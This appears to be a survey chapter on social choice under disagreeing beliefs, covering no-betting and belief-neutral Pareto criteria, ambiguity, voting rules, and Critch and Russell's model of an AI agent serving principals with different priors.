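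The criterion has two versions. In the first, the observer adds up people's expected utilities, using weights the observer chooses. Option x is *belief-neutral superior* to option y if its total is at least as high under every reasonable belief and strictly higher under at least one. The second version requires no weights. An outcome is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, for every reasonable belief, some other feasible outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody if everyone held that belief. It is *belief-neutral efficient* if no such alternative exists under any reasonable belief.

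Their example, from a textbook by David Kreps, is a bet between the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Robert Wilson about what was inside a pillow. Stiglitz was 90 percent sure that the filling was natural, and Wilson was 90 percent sure that it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100, but they had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner would replace it for $50. Each therefore expected to gain 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = $35. Together they lose $50 whatever the filling is, so if both are risk neutral and their utilities have equal weights, not betting is belief-neutral superior.

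The bet is also belief-neutral inefficient. Given Stiglitz's beliefs, Wilson could pay Stiglitz $80 and leave the pillow intact. Stiglitz would get $80 instead of an expected $35, and Wilson would lose $80 instead of an expected $85. Given Wilson's beliefs, a payment from Stiglitz to Wilson would be better for both. Which payment works depends on the belief, but under every reasonable belief some payment is better for both than destroying the pillow.

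By contrast, the no-betting test doesn't rank the bet against leaving the pillow alone. The bet fails the test's second condition, and leaving the pillow alone fails the first because both men want to bet. So the test removes one argument for the bet but gives the observer no reason to stop it.

Ann and Bob's bet on oil, however, is belief-neutral efficient. The bet wastes nothing and neither of them minds risk, so if the same probability is used for both, no alternative could benefit one without harming the other. The belief-neutral criterion therefore detects waste and unwanted risk from betting, but not spurious agreement itself.

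The criterion also leaves some cases undecided. Suppose Wilson thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the pillow contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow would bring a social benefit of $100. If the probability of poison is r, the total expected gain from the bet is 100r − 50(1 − r) = 150r − 50, which is positive only when r is above 1/3. Reasonable beliefs run from 10 to 90 percent, on both sides of 1/3, so the criterion ranks neither option above the other. When the criterion classifies no outcome as efficient or inefficient, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the observer not to intervene.

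### Testing each person's gain under everyone's beliefs

Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter test than no-betting Pareto dominance. Act f *unanimity Pareto dominates* act g if everyone involved prefers f, and f also has higher expected utility for each person under every other person's probabilities. With n people, this means comparing n² pairs of expected utilities.

Two examples involving parents illustrate the tests. A mother who sees her children betting against each other may ask them for one consistent story in which they both gain, which is what the no-betting test requires. A father whose daughter wants to trade with a stranger might instead ask whether she thinks the trade is good for the stranger too. If she doesn't, she is taking advantage of what she considers the stranger's mistake, and the unanimity test excludes such trades.

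The two tests give different results for the following deal. Ada, an entrepreneur, will have to work 16 hours a day for three years to make her company succeed. Babbage, an investor, would provide $1 million in return for half of the profit, and success would give each of them $4.5 million. Ada thinks success is 90 percent likely, and Babbage thinks it is 30 percent likely. Suppose both are risk neutral, and the work is as bad for Ada as losing $2 million. At her probability, she expects to gain 0.9 × 4.5 − 2 = $2.05 million, but at his, she would expect to lose $0.65 million. Babbage would expect to gain at either probability. The deal passes the no-betting test because both would expect to gain if success were 90 percent likely, but it fails the unanimity test because Babbage thinks the deal is bad for Ada.

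We can now compare all three criteria for the farmer's contracts.

| | No-betting | Unanimity | Belief-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full insurance** | Improvement | Not an improvement | Efficient |
| **Insurance plus a bet** | Improvement | Not an improvement | Inefficient |
| **Large bet on hail** | Not an improvement | Not an improvement | Inefficient |
| **Full insurance, if the farmer thinks hail is 28% likely and the insurer 26%** | Improvement | Improvement | Efficient |

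The first two criteria compare each contract with having no contract, while the third classifies each outcome separately. Only full insurance is belief-neutral efficient. If the farmer's wealth is risky, then under any shared probability the insurer could guarantee him its expected value instead. This would benefit the farmer and cost the insurer nothing on average. Having no contract also leaves the farmer's wealth risky, so it is belief-neutral inefficient.

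With the original beliefs, full insurance fails the unanimity test because each side thinks the other is getting a bad deal. At the insurer's 10 percent, the farmer would be better off without insurance, and at the farmer's 40 percent, the insurer would expect to lose €26,400. No other price for full insurance would pass the test, because at 10 percent the farmer gains only if his guaranteed wealth is above about €369,000, while at 40 percent the insurer gains only if that wealth is below about €298,000.

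The unanimity test therefore seems too strict as a rule for markets, though it may suit an adviser who owes loyalty to both sides. Its advantage is that if it favours h over f and f over g, it must also favour h over g. The no-betting test doesn't guarantee this. In an example from Gayer and colleagues, one trade is good for two people at shared probabilities between 1/3 and 2/5, and a second is good for both between 3/5 and 2/3. Each trade passes the test, but together they amount to a pure bet in which one person gains 4 units of utility and the other loses 4. Traders can't get around the test this way if they start without risk and each step only redistributes existing money.

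### Qu's belief-consistent criterion

Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, keeps the hypothetical shared probability function but requires it to match everyone's probability for an event when they all give the same one.

Qu illustrates this with another pillow, which may contain goose down, feathers or polyester. The buyers, Alice and Bob, agree on a 10 percent chance of goose down, in which case they will resell the pillow for a profit. Otherwise, they will cut it open, and whoever loses the bet will pay the winner $10 and cover the pillow's $90 price alone.

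| | Goose down | Feathers | Polyester | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's gain** | $30 | −$100 | $10 | $1 |
| **Bob's gain** | $30 | $10 | −$100 | $1 |
| **Alice's probability** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| **Bob's probability** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |

The bet passes the no-betting test, since both would gain if goose down were, say, 70 percent likely and feathers 20 percent. But both can gain at a shared probability only if goose down is more than 60 percent likely. They agree it is only 10 percent likely, so the bet fails Qu's test. Abigail and Bart's project also fails Qu's test, because they agree that state 3 has probability zero.

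The same idea can apply to people who aren't trading with each other. Brunnermeier and colleagues discuss drivers who know the average risk of an accident but think accidents happen to other people. Suppose 100 drivers agree that five of them will have an accident, but each puts their own chance at 1 percent. The discomfort of wearing a seat belt lowers a driver's utility by 3 units, and the belt prevents a loss of 100 units in an accident. Each driver expects a benefit of only 1 unit from a belt, so all of them want to repeal a law that makes belts compulsory.

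The repeal passes the no-betting test because everyone would gain if everyone's risk were 1 percent. It fails Qu's test because five accidents among 100 drivers mean an average risk of 5 percent, so at least one driver must be better off with a belt. The law is also better under the belief-neutral criterion if all drivers count equally, because under any driver's beliefs, belts prevent a total expected loss of 500 and cost 300.

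Qu's repair works only when people agree exactly. If Bob thinks goose down is 10.1 percent likely and reduces his probability for polyester to 9.9 percent, he and Alice no longer agree on the probability of any filling. The repair then allows any shared probability, so the bet on the pillow passes. Requiring the shared probability of goose down to lie between Alice's and Bob's would be more robust. But people's probabilities can also be close, or even identical, because each person lacks information that the others have, as in the urn example.

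Qu acknowledges that a regulator would need to know people's beliefs to use the criterion, but thinks it is less likely than the belief-neutral and unanimity criteria to discourage useful trade.

### Should anyone restrict these trades?

The usual case for free financial markets is that competitive trade can exhaust all mutual gains in expected utility, as in Starr's economy. Gilboa and colleagues qualify this argument. If the only remaining ways to make everyone better off by their own beliefs are bets, an observer may reasonably prefer that people not make them. But this doesn't mean anyone should ban bets, and there are several reasons not to interfere.

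Betting can make prices more informative. If someone studies the weather and trades on what she learns, other people can learn from the price without doing the research themselves. This reduces the reward for research, so there may be too little of it. Brunnermeier and colleagues note that people who expect to beat the market have an additional reason to collect information. A farmer who only wants insurance could then benefit from a price that reflects their research. This is a good argument for tolerating some speculation, but it depends on how much the extra information helps people like the farmer.

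Another reason is that hedging and betting are hard to separate in practice. The theorem about bets assumes that people start without risk, but people's wealth already depends on their health, their jobs and the stock market. Gilboa and colleagues suggest extending the theorem to bets that are statistically independent of people's other risks, such as a bet between two friends on a football match. But if one of them owns a bar next to the stadium, the same bet could be insurance against a quiet evening. A regulator can't tell from the contract alone whether it is a bet or a hedge.

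Betting may also be fun. Stiglitz and Wilson might have enjoyed their argument enough to justify the cost of a pillow, and the observer would have to ask them to find out. Even if they bet only because each expected to win, one can object that stopping them is paternalistic.

The case for restrictions is strongest when betting wastes resources or exposes people to large losses. Besides the pillow, examples from Brunnermeier and colleagues include companies that may invest too much when optimists drive up their share price, and investors who borrowed to buy assets and may have to sell them quickly at a loss. But disagreement can also be useful, because optimistic buyers can keep a market going when sellers know more about the goods than buyers do.

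*A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank whole market structures when beliefs differ, and describes circumstances in which borrowing limits, transaction costs or missing markets are desirable. According to Gilboa and colleagues, this criterion considers sets of possible beliefs for the planner and for each person, and judges an outcome by the lowest expected utility anyone has under any of them.

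A variation on the bet on oil shows why such an observer might want limits. Suppose Ann and Bob now have logarithmic utility, which makes them averse to risk, and bet all their money on each of 30 similar events in a row. Logarithmic utility leads each of them to divide their money between the two outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. The ratio of Ann's money to Bob's therefore doubles each time her favoured outcome occurs and halves each time it doesn't. If she is right that it happens two thirds of the time, it will typically occur in 20 of the 30 rounds. She then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much money as Bob, who has about 0.2 cents left of his original dollar. Even if both are wrong and the outcomes are equally likely, a split of 18 to 12 is not unusual and leaves one person with 64 times as much as the other.

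Both bettors expect to win when they start, so both would oppose a limit on betting. An observer who cares about the loser has a reason to impose a limit even without knowing who will lose. Whether that reason justifies the limit depends on how much useful insurance the limit would also prevent.

Restrictions are easiest to justify for institutions that manage other people's money. Gilboa and colleagues imagine a regulator who asks a pension fund and an investment bank to defend a large trade. The two would have to list the possible states and what each party gets in them, then name a single belief under which neither loses. The regulator would specify how risk-averse each type of institution should be, so that neither could justify a trade by claiming to enjoy risk. Gayer and colleagues show that a computer can check efficiently whether such a belief exists.

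Like Nehring's trustees, a fund's managers can't claim a right to make their own mistakes. The proposal's main weakness is that the parties supply the model. They could include an unlikely state in which everyone gains, or combine a bet with enough real insurance for the package to pass. A regulator would therefore have to check the list of states as carefully as the arithmetic, and might do better with Qu's criterion when there are reliable statistics that everyone accepts.

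### Choosing a voting rule

*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) applies similar ideas to people who must choose a voting rule before they know what they will vote on. In its example of spurious unanimity, supporters and opponents of an amendment each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side. Both groups welcome a two-thirds rule because each expects to get its way.

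A rule's *responsiveness* to a person is the probability that the group's decision matches that person's vote, and it measures how good the rule is for that person. The rule's *inverse* always produces the opposite decision, so if nobody's responsiveness is above one half, the inverse is at least as good for everyone. A rule is *robust* for a set of probability distributions over votes if, under each distribution in the set, at least one person's responsiveness is above one half. When the set consists of all mixtures of the voters' beliefs, robustness is the same as belief-neutral efficiency in a choice between the rule and its inverse.

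For example, suppose nine people use a two-thirds rule, so a proposal needs six votes to pass. Exactly five of them will support it, and every group of five is equally likely. The proposal always fails, which matches the votes of only four people, so each person's responsiveness is 4/9. The two-thirds rule is therefore not robust for any set that includes this distribution. Under simple majority, the proposal passes and each person's responsiveness is 5/9.

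The main theorem resembles the one about weighted utilities in trade, and its proof uses a result that von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to prove the minimax theorem. A rule is robust exactly when the voters can be given non-negative weights that make their weighted average responsiveness greater than one half under every distribution in the set. If the set contains all distributions, the only robust rules are weighted majority rules that never produce a tie. Simple majority is the only one that treats all voters equally when their number is odd, and no robust rule treats them equally when it is even. A group with an even number of voters can still avoid ties by giving someone a casting vote.

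Robustness in this sense is a low standard, since it requires only that one person do better than with the inverse rule. But Nakada and colleagues show that when voters evaluate the rule by their own beliefs, only dictatorship guarantees that at least one of them expects a responsiveness above one half, whatever those beliefs are. Under any other rule, each person loses in at least one possible pattern of votes. If each is certain that such a pattern will occur, they all expect to lose and prefer the inverse rule. With simple majority and three voters, this happens when each is sure that the other two will outvote them. They unanimously reject majority rule, but at least two of them are wrong, because at most one person can be in the minority.

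## Aggregation when beliefs are imprecise

Most people in the examples so far give each event a single probability. Few people could honestly do this for global warming of 4°C or more, because climate scientists consider a range of models plausible and these models give it different probabilities. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves *ambiguity*. They represent it with a *belief set*, which contains every probability function a person considers plausible.

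In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) give the example of the French and British governments evaluating a European climate policy. The French government thinks the probability of 4°C of warming is between 10 and 50 percent, and the British government thinks it is between 40 and 60 percent. Both governments therefore consider 45 percent plausible, and this overlap makes it easier to respect their unanimous preferences.

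### Two rules for a set of probabilities

The economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule under which a person with a belief set prefers one act to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. Danan and his co-authors call this an *unambiguous* preference. If each act does better under some of the probabilities, the person leaves the two unranked.

Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced the *worst-case rule* in 1989, under the name maxmin expected utility. A person who follows it values each act at its lowest expected utility across all the probabilities in the set.

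Suppose France can have either 30 units of utility for certain or 100 units if there is severe warming. The second option has an expected utility of between 10 and 50 units. Under Bewley's rule, France can't rank the two options. Under the worst-case rule, it values the second option at 10 units and takes the 30. If the certain amount were 60 units, France would prefer it under either rule.

### When belief sets overlap

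Suppose the two governments are considering a treaty to build sea walls along the British coast. French companies would get the contracts, but France would have to help pay for repairs if warming were severe. Without the treaty, each government has a utility of 0.

| | Severe warming | No severe warming | Plausible probabilities of severe warming | Expected utility of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
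| **France** | −3 | 4 | 10–50% | 0.5 to 3.3 |
| **Britain** | 8 | −5 | 40–60% | 0.2 to 2.8 |
| **Sum** | 5 | −1 | | |

Both governments prefer the treaty under every probability they consider plausible. Danan and colleagues' *unambiguous Pareto principle* requires society to share such a preference. If the individuals' utilities are independent in Mongin's sense, the principle holds exactly when two conditions are met:

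- Society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions (plus a constant), with no negative weights and at least one positive weight.
- Society's belief set contains only probabilities that everyone with a positive weight considers plausible.

In this example, society can use only probabilities of severe warming from 40 to 50 percent. Suppose a choice affects only France, which thinks severe warming is at most 50 percent likely. France then considers 50 units for certain at least as good as 100 units if severe warming occurs. Britain is indifferent, so society must agree with France and therefore cannot use any probability above 50 percent. A similar choice that affects only Britain excludes every probability below 40 percent.

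If society weighs the two governments equally, the treaty is worth 6p − 1 when severe warming has probability p. This value is between 1.4 and 2 for the permitted probabilities, so society approves the treaty.

Mongin's impossibility result is the special case in which each individual considers only one probability plausible. The impossibility remains even if society can have its own set of plausible probabilities.

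When individuals' sets of probabilities overlap, society's set is at least as precise as that of each individual it gives weight to. This is reasonable if the individuals have different but compatible evidence. If French data rule out probabilities above 50 percent and British data rule out probabilities below 40 percent, a planner with both sets of data should use the range from 40 to 50 percent. But if the ranges reflect only judgement, the true probability needn't lie where they overlap. If France's range were 10 to 41 percent, society would have to use 40 to 41 percent, a nearly exact probability at the edge of both governments' ranges.

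The principle also favors confident people. If France became sure that the probability was exactly 42 percent, society could give France weight only by adopting that figure. Danan and colleagues describe this as an individual forcing "certitude" on society.

### When belief sets do not overlap

Now suppose France considers only probabilities from 10 to 30 percent plausible, so the two ranges no longer overlap. The governments can then agree on a wasteful bet. If severe warming occurs, France transfers 65 units of utility to Britain. Otherwise, Britain transfers 35 to France. Each government also loses 1 unit in arranging the bet.

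France expects to gain at least 35 − 100 × 0.3 − 1 = 4 units, and Britain expects to gain at least 100 × 0.4 − 35 − 1 = 4 units, so the unambiguous Pareto principle requires an observer to accept the bet. But their total utility falls by 2 whatever happens to the climate, so an observer who weighs them equally will reject the bet under any belief set. Spurious unanimity therefore also arises when people hold ranges of probabilities instead of single ones.

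When the ranges overlap, the two governments can't both unambiguously favor a bet like this. Any probability in the overlap would have to give both of them an expected gain, which is impossible if the bet lowers the total in every state. For the same reason, an unambiguous agreement between people with overlapping belief sets always passes the no-betting test of Gilboa and colleagues, if breaking even counts as good enough.

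Danan and colleagues therefore propose a weaker principle that applies only to *common-taste acts*, whose possible outcomes everyone values in the same way, apart from the choice of zero and unit of the utility scale. In the simplest case, there are two possible outcomes, and everyone considers one good and the other bad. If everyone prefers act f to act g, they all think f is more likely to bring the good outcome, and they would still agree if they pooled their beliefs.

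Under this principle, society's utility function is again a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions. Society's belief set must lie inside the *convex hull* of the individuals' belief sets, which contains every probability function that someone considers plausible and every weighted average of these. If one government's range is 10–30 percent and the other's is 40–60 percent, the convex hull is 10–60 percent. It includes 35 percent, an average of 30 and 40 that neither government considers plausible.

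Society can't go outside this range. Both governments think severe warming is at most 60 percent likely, so they would rather have a known 60 percent chance of the good outcome than get it only if there is severe warming. Society has to share this preference, but it wouldn't if it considered, say, a 65 percent chance of severe warming plausible.

The convex hull is only an upper limit, so society may use all of it, part of it, or a single probability such as 35 percent. When individuals have precise beliefs, the result is linear pooling if society's beliefs are also precise, and essentially the belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and colleagues if society uses the whole convex hull.

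### What is lost when society cannot rank two options

The weaker principle doesn't apply to the treaty, because the two governments value its outcomes differently. Suppose France's range is 10 to 50 percent again and society uses the range from 10 to 60 percent. The treaty is then worth between −0.4 and 2.6, so society can't rank it against having no treaty, even though each government wants it at every probability in its own range. The belief-neutral criterion leaves some policies unranked for the same reason, as *Robust Social Planning* (2025) points out.

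Treating unranked options as equally good leads to a contradiction. Suppose a second version of the treaty adds 0.1 to the total in both states. It is better than the first version, but its value is between −0.3 and 2.7, so society can't rank it against having no treaty either. If society counted both versions as exactly as good as no treaty, it would have to count them as equally good, even though the second is better.

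A society that switches freely between unranked options can also end up with less than it started with. It could give up a grant that is certain to add 0.1 to the total in exchange for the treaty, then cancel the treaty and end up with 0. It can't rank the options in either exchange, but the grant is better than nothing. To avoid this, society has to remember what it has already given up.

An incomplete ranking still rules out some options. Danan and colleagues call an option *optimal* if society doesn't strictly prefer any other available option. To find optimal options, an observer can take each probability in the interior of society's range and see which option has the highest expected utility. This method finds every optimal option if a finite list of linear limits, such as budgets, determines what is available. A wider range leaves more optimal options, which they present as flexibility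 for the policymaker.

The policymaker then needs a way to choose among these options. Danan and colleagues consider complete, transitive rankings that preserve society's existing preferences and meet a mild continuity condition. They prove that any such ranking gives each option f the value

α(f) × (lowest expected utility of f) + (1 − α(f)) × (highest expected utility of f)

The number α(f), between 0 and 1, measures how cautiously the policymaker evaluates f. The treaty's value is 2.6 − 3α, so the policymaker approves it if α is below about 0.87. Setting α to 1 for every option gives the worst-case rule. A rule that uses a single probability also has this form. At a probability of 35 percent, the treaty's value is 1.1, which corresponds to an α of 0.5.

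Because α can differ between options, this result does little to limit the policymaker. Someone who dislikes the treaty can evaluate it with an α of 0.9 and say that caution requires rejecting it. With a wide belief set, society does not have to choose a disputed probability, but it must still choose how cautious to be, which is equally open to dispute.

### A cautious society of confident people

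Society can face ambiguity even when none of its members do. In *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors*, Alon and Gayer (2016) start with individuals who each have a single probability function and maximise expected utility in Savage's framework. Because these individuals disagree, society may consider several probabilities plausible, and Alon and Gayer assume that society applies the worst-case rule to those probabilities.

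According to Danan and colleagues, Alon and Gayer's conditions correspond to the unanimity test that Gayer and colleagues proposed for trades. Society must follow a unanimous preference if each person would keep it after adopting anyone else's probabilities. Society's utility function is then a weighted average of the individuals' utility functions, and its belief set contains only weighted averages of their probabilities. As *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* puts it, society "does not add ambiguity beyond disagreement on beliefs". If everyone has the same probabilities, society shares them and maximises expected utility.

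When Ann and Bob decide whether to move the town's market, Ann puts the probability of a new road at 80 percent and Bob puts it at 20 percent. Moving has a total utility of 5 with the road and −5 without it. If society considers every probability from 20 to 80 percent plausible, the expected total utility of moving is between −3 and 3. The worst-case rule uses −3, so society leaves the market where it is.

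This decision doesn't depend on which site is the status quo. If the market were already at the new site, society would move it back, because the old site is certain to be worth 0. Under Bewley's rule, society couldn't rank the sites in either case.

The worst-case rule therefore always produces a decision, but Ann and Bob may find this one hard to accept, because both want to move and neither is averse to ambiguity. Society is cautious because they disagree, so its caution needs a separate justification, such as a duty to protect whichever of them turns out to be wrong.

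### Respecting people who reserve judgement

Danan and colleagues' principles apply only when everyone has a definite preference. Leo Kurata and Kensei Nakamura argue that reserving judgement is informative too. Suppose some people prefer policy A to policy B and the rest can't compare them. The usual Pareto principle doesn't apply, but nobody thinks B is at least as good as A. Kurata and Nakamura consider requiring that society not judge B at least as good as A either.

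Without restrictions, their principle leads to spurious unanimity even between people with the same belief set. In an example from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which gives each of them a utility of 0. The reform's results depend on whether state A or state B occurs, and both politicians consider every probability of state A from 20 to 80 percent plausible.

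| | Utility in state A | Utility in state B | Expected utility if A is 20% likely | Expected utility if A is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 30 | −70 | −50 | 10 |
| **Bob** | −70 | 30 | 10 | −50 |
| **Sum** | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |

Neither Ann nor Bob can say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because the reform is better for Ann if state A is 80 percent likely and better for Bob if it is 20 percent likely. The unrestricted principle therefore prohibits society from judging the status quo at least as good. But the reform lowers the sum of their utilities by 40 units in either state.

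Kurata and Nakamura prove that when tastes are diverse, society can follow the unrestricted principle only if it gives weight to just one person's tastes or just to people who share a single precise probability function. The usual principle is more permissive because it requires only one probability that everyone considers plausible.

They therefore limit their principle to choices without disagreement about tastes. They call this *common-taste Pareto\**, with an asterisk to distinguish it from Danan and colleagues' common-taste principle. Suppose both politicians get 30 from the reform in state A and −70 in state B, so that each wants it only if state A is more than 70 percent likely. Ann's range is now 60 to 80 percent and Bob's is 20 to 30 percent. Ann can't decide and Bob is against the reform, so neither judges it at least as good as the status quo.

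Under Danan and colleagues' weaker principle, society could still adopt Ann's highest figure, 80 percent, as its only probability and approve the reform. Common-taste Pareto\* rules this out. Kurata and Nakamura prove that this principle holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' and, however we pick one probability function from each person's set, society's belief set contains at least one weighted average of the functions picked.

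The pair of probabilities that restricts society most is 60 percent from Ann's set and 30 percent from Bob's. Society must consider at least one figure from 30 to 60 percent plausible. One such figure is enough, because it also lies between any other pair drawn from their sets.

For the French and British ranges of 10–50 and 40–60 percent, the condition requires more of society, which must include every figure from 40 to 50 percent. For example, if we pick 45 percent from both ranges, every average of the two is 45 percent, so society must include it. A society that also follows the unambiguous Pareto principle and gives both governments weight can't include any other figure.

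The theorem also prevents society from being more confident than people who share the same doubts. If everyone's probability range is 20 to 80 percent, Danan and colleagues' principles allow society to use 70 percent alone, but combining their common-taste principle with Kurata and Nakamura's requires society to use the whole range. Using the whole range seems right when it reflects real gaps in the evidence.

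The drawback is that society can't always have a complete ranking. If nobody can compare f and g, and everyone has the same tastes, society has to leave them unranked too. Kurata and Nakamura suggest treating the incomplete ranking as a first stage and completing it with a rule about caution. They acknowledge that the completed ranking no longer satisfies their principle.

### Uncertain tastes instead of uncertain probabilities

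People may also reserve judgement because they are unsure what they want. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, study people who agree about probabilities but each have a set of plausible utility functions. If all of these functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way, respecting negative judgements is equivalent to a similar condition. Whichever utility function we pick from each person's set, some weighted sum of the chosen functions must represent one of society's utility functions.

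Here, the unrestricted principle doesn't force society to follow one person's tastes. Suppose Ann and Bob each think a reform might be worth 10 or −50 to them, depending on what they really value. It could be worth 10 to both, for a total of 20, so society has a reason to reserve judgement. In the earlier example, they couldn't both gain, because Ann gained only if state A was likely and Bob only if it was unlikely, and state A can't have a probability of both 80 and 20 percent.

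### Trade between people who face ambiguity

Belief sets also affect which trades count as improvements. The no-betting test requires a trade to benefit everyone under some shared probability function. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that this test may be too narrow, because people who face ambiguity can have good reasons for trading that no single probability function captures. They propose looking for a shared belief set under which the trade makes nobody worse off, as judged by the worst-case rule.

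Suppose Ann sells ice cream and Bob sells umbrellas. Both think the probability of a dry summer is between 25 and 75 percent. They can pool their income and share it equally, but keeping joint accounts lowers each person's utility by 1 unit.

| | Dry summer | Wet summer | Worst-case expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann alone** | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| **Bob alone** | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |
| **Each, if they pool their income** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

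Pooling benefits Ann only if the probability of a dry summer is below 40 percent, and Bob only if it is above 60 percent. No single probability satisfies both conditions, so pooling fails the original test. But if Ann and Bob share a range of probabilities from 25 to 75 percent, pooling raises each person's worst-case expected utility from 2.5 to 4, so it passes the wider test.

Every trade that passes the original test (with breaking even allowed) also passes the wider one, because a single probability function is a belief set with one member. Gilboa and Samuelson also prove that the wider test accepts no additional trades when everyone starts without risk, because if a trade's lowest expected utility over a belief set is at least what each person already has, every probability in the set justifies the trade. The wider test therefore doesn't make pure bets acceptable, and it matters only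 when people already face uncertainty, as Ann and Bob do.

Ann and Bob's agreement to pool may still be suspicious. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, call it *spurious hedging* when people with the same belief set want protection against opposite events. Ann fears a wet summer and Bob fears a dry one. Pooling lowers their total utility from 10 to 8 whatever the weather, so an observer who adds up utilities will reject it.

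In another example from Danan and colleagues, a country's fish stocks will die out if the sea warms by 3 degrees or more. Its technology sector wants to sell a defence mechanism that would protect the fish but reduce catches if the warming is smaller. The fishing sector considers anything from 2 to 4 degrees possible and supports the mechanism because of the worst case. But if a neighbouring country had agreed to share its safe waters after a large rise, the fishing sector would no longer want the mechanism. Preferences based on the worst case can depend heavily on what other protection people have, which is why Danan and colleagues apply their Pareto principles only to unambiguous preferences.

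There is still a case for allowing Ann and Bob to pool their income. Unlike the duellists, they have the same beliefs, and neither has to be mistaken. Each gives up a chance of 10 units for a certain 4, and may reasonably prefer not to depend on odds that nobody knows. A regulator could accept this reason without claiming that their agreement increases total utility.

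## An AI agent that serves principals with different priors

Pooling two incomes is a single decision, but a shared machine will make many decisions for its owners and learn about the world as it goes. Critch asked what such a machine should do when its owners disagree about what it will observe in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Critch and Russell developed his answer further in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). They call the owners *principals*, the people or bodies an agent acts for. The principals could be a couple with a domestic robot or two nations with a powerful AI system.

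Critch is mainly concerned about the nations. If they can't agree on how a shared system should behave, each may build its own and rush to finish first, leaving less time to make either system safe. He therefore looks for agreements that each side finds attractive given its own beliefs.

In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, Dai (2008) had already noticed that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a single AI that is rational by the standards of decision theory, but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. The impossibility theorems give one reason to expect this when the AIs have different beliefs and tastes.

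### One policy and two models of the world

A *policy* specifies what the agent will do after every possible sequence of observations and actions. The principals choose it before the agent starts, and the agent remembers everything that happens. Each principal judges the policy by their own model of the world, which has four parts:

- the states the environment could be in
- the probability that each action will change one state into another
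- the probability of each observation in each state
- the principal's utility for every sequence of states.

Computer scientists call the resulting decision problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The two principals' models must have the same actions, observations and number of steps. The principals can disagree about everything else, even about which states are possible.

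Critch and Russell also assume that the principals have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's beliefs. Negotiators would normally learn something from each other's opinions. The model starts after this learning has stopped, when each principal knows what the other believes and neither wants to change their mind. By Aumann's theorem, ideal Bayesians can still disagree at this point only if their priors differ.

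In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch says that priors differ because genes and culture shape people's beliefs before they meet. But he doubts that people often have common knowledge of a disagreement. In his experience, a longer conversation always uncovers a miscommunication or a difference in information. His model therefore describes negotiators who have talked longer than most people do.

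### Dividing a cake

Critch and Russell's main example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each has a utility of 0 for no cake, 20 for half and 30 for the whole cake. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure it will be green. The robot will see the cake before dividing it.

The robot could always split the cake, which gives each person 20. Or it could give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, so both prefer this policy. It amounts to a bet on the colour, and it appeals to both only because they disagree about what the colour will be.

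There are three ways to divide the cake and two colours, so the robot has nine policies that don't involve chance. The table lists six of them. Each person's expected utility depends on their own probabilities.

| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| **All to Alice** | **All to Bob** | **27** | **27** |
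| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| Split | Split | 20 | 20 |

The first five policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that any policy one principal likes better is worse for the other. Always splitting the cake is not Pareto-optimal, because both principals prefer the bet.

Harsanyi's theorem suggests a robot that looks at the cake and then maximises r × (Alice's utility) + (1 − r) × (Bob's utility) for some fixed r. For this robot, giving Alice everything is worth 30r and splitting the cake is worth 20. It gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, and splits the cake if r is between the two. At exactly 2/3, giving Alice everything and splitting the cake are tied, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour, but Bob would never get more than half. So no fixed r gives both people an expected utility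 of 27.

### The Pareto-optimal control theorem

To find out what a Pareto-optimal agent does instead, we can plot each policy as a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. The agent can also choose between two policies at random before it starts, which gives a point on the line segment between them, so the points form a convex set. In the cake example, this set is a polygon, and the five Pareto-optimal policies are the corners of its upper right boundary.

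For every point on that boundary, there is a straight line that touches the set there without cutting through it. In algebra, this means that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that are not negative and add up to 1. E₁ is an expected value by Alice's probabilities, and E₂ is one by Bob's. The bet maximises this sum whenever Alice's weight is between 2/11 and 9/11, or about 18 and 82 percent. (Zero weights need some care, since an agent that gives Bob no weight might miss a chance to help him at no cost to Alice.)

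The weights can be treated as probabilities. Suppose a coin lands on "Alice" with probability w₁ and on "Bob" with probability w₂. Whichever name comes up, the world works as that person believes, and the agent's score is that person's utility. The agent never sees how the coin lands. Its expected score from a policy is w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], so a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two principals exactly when it is optimal in this combined decision problem.

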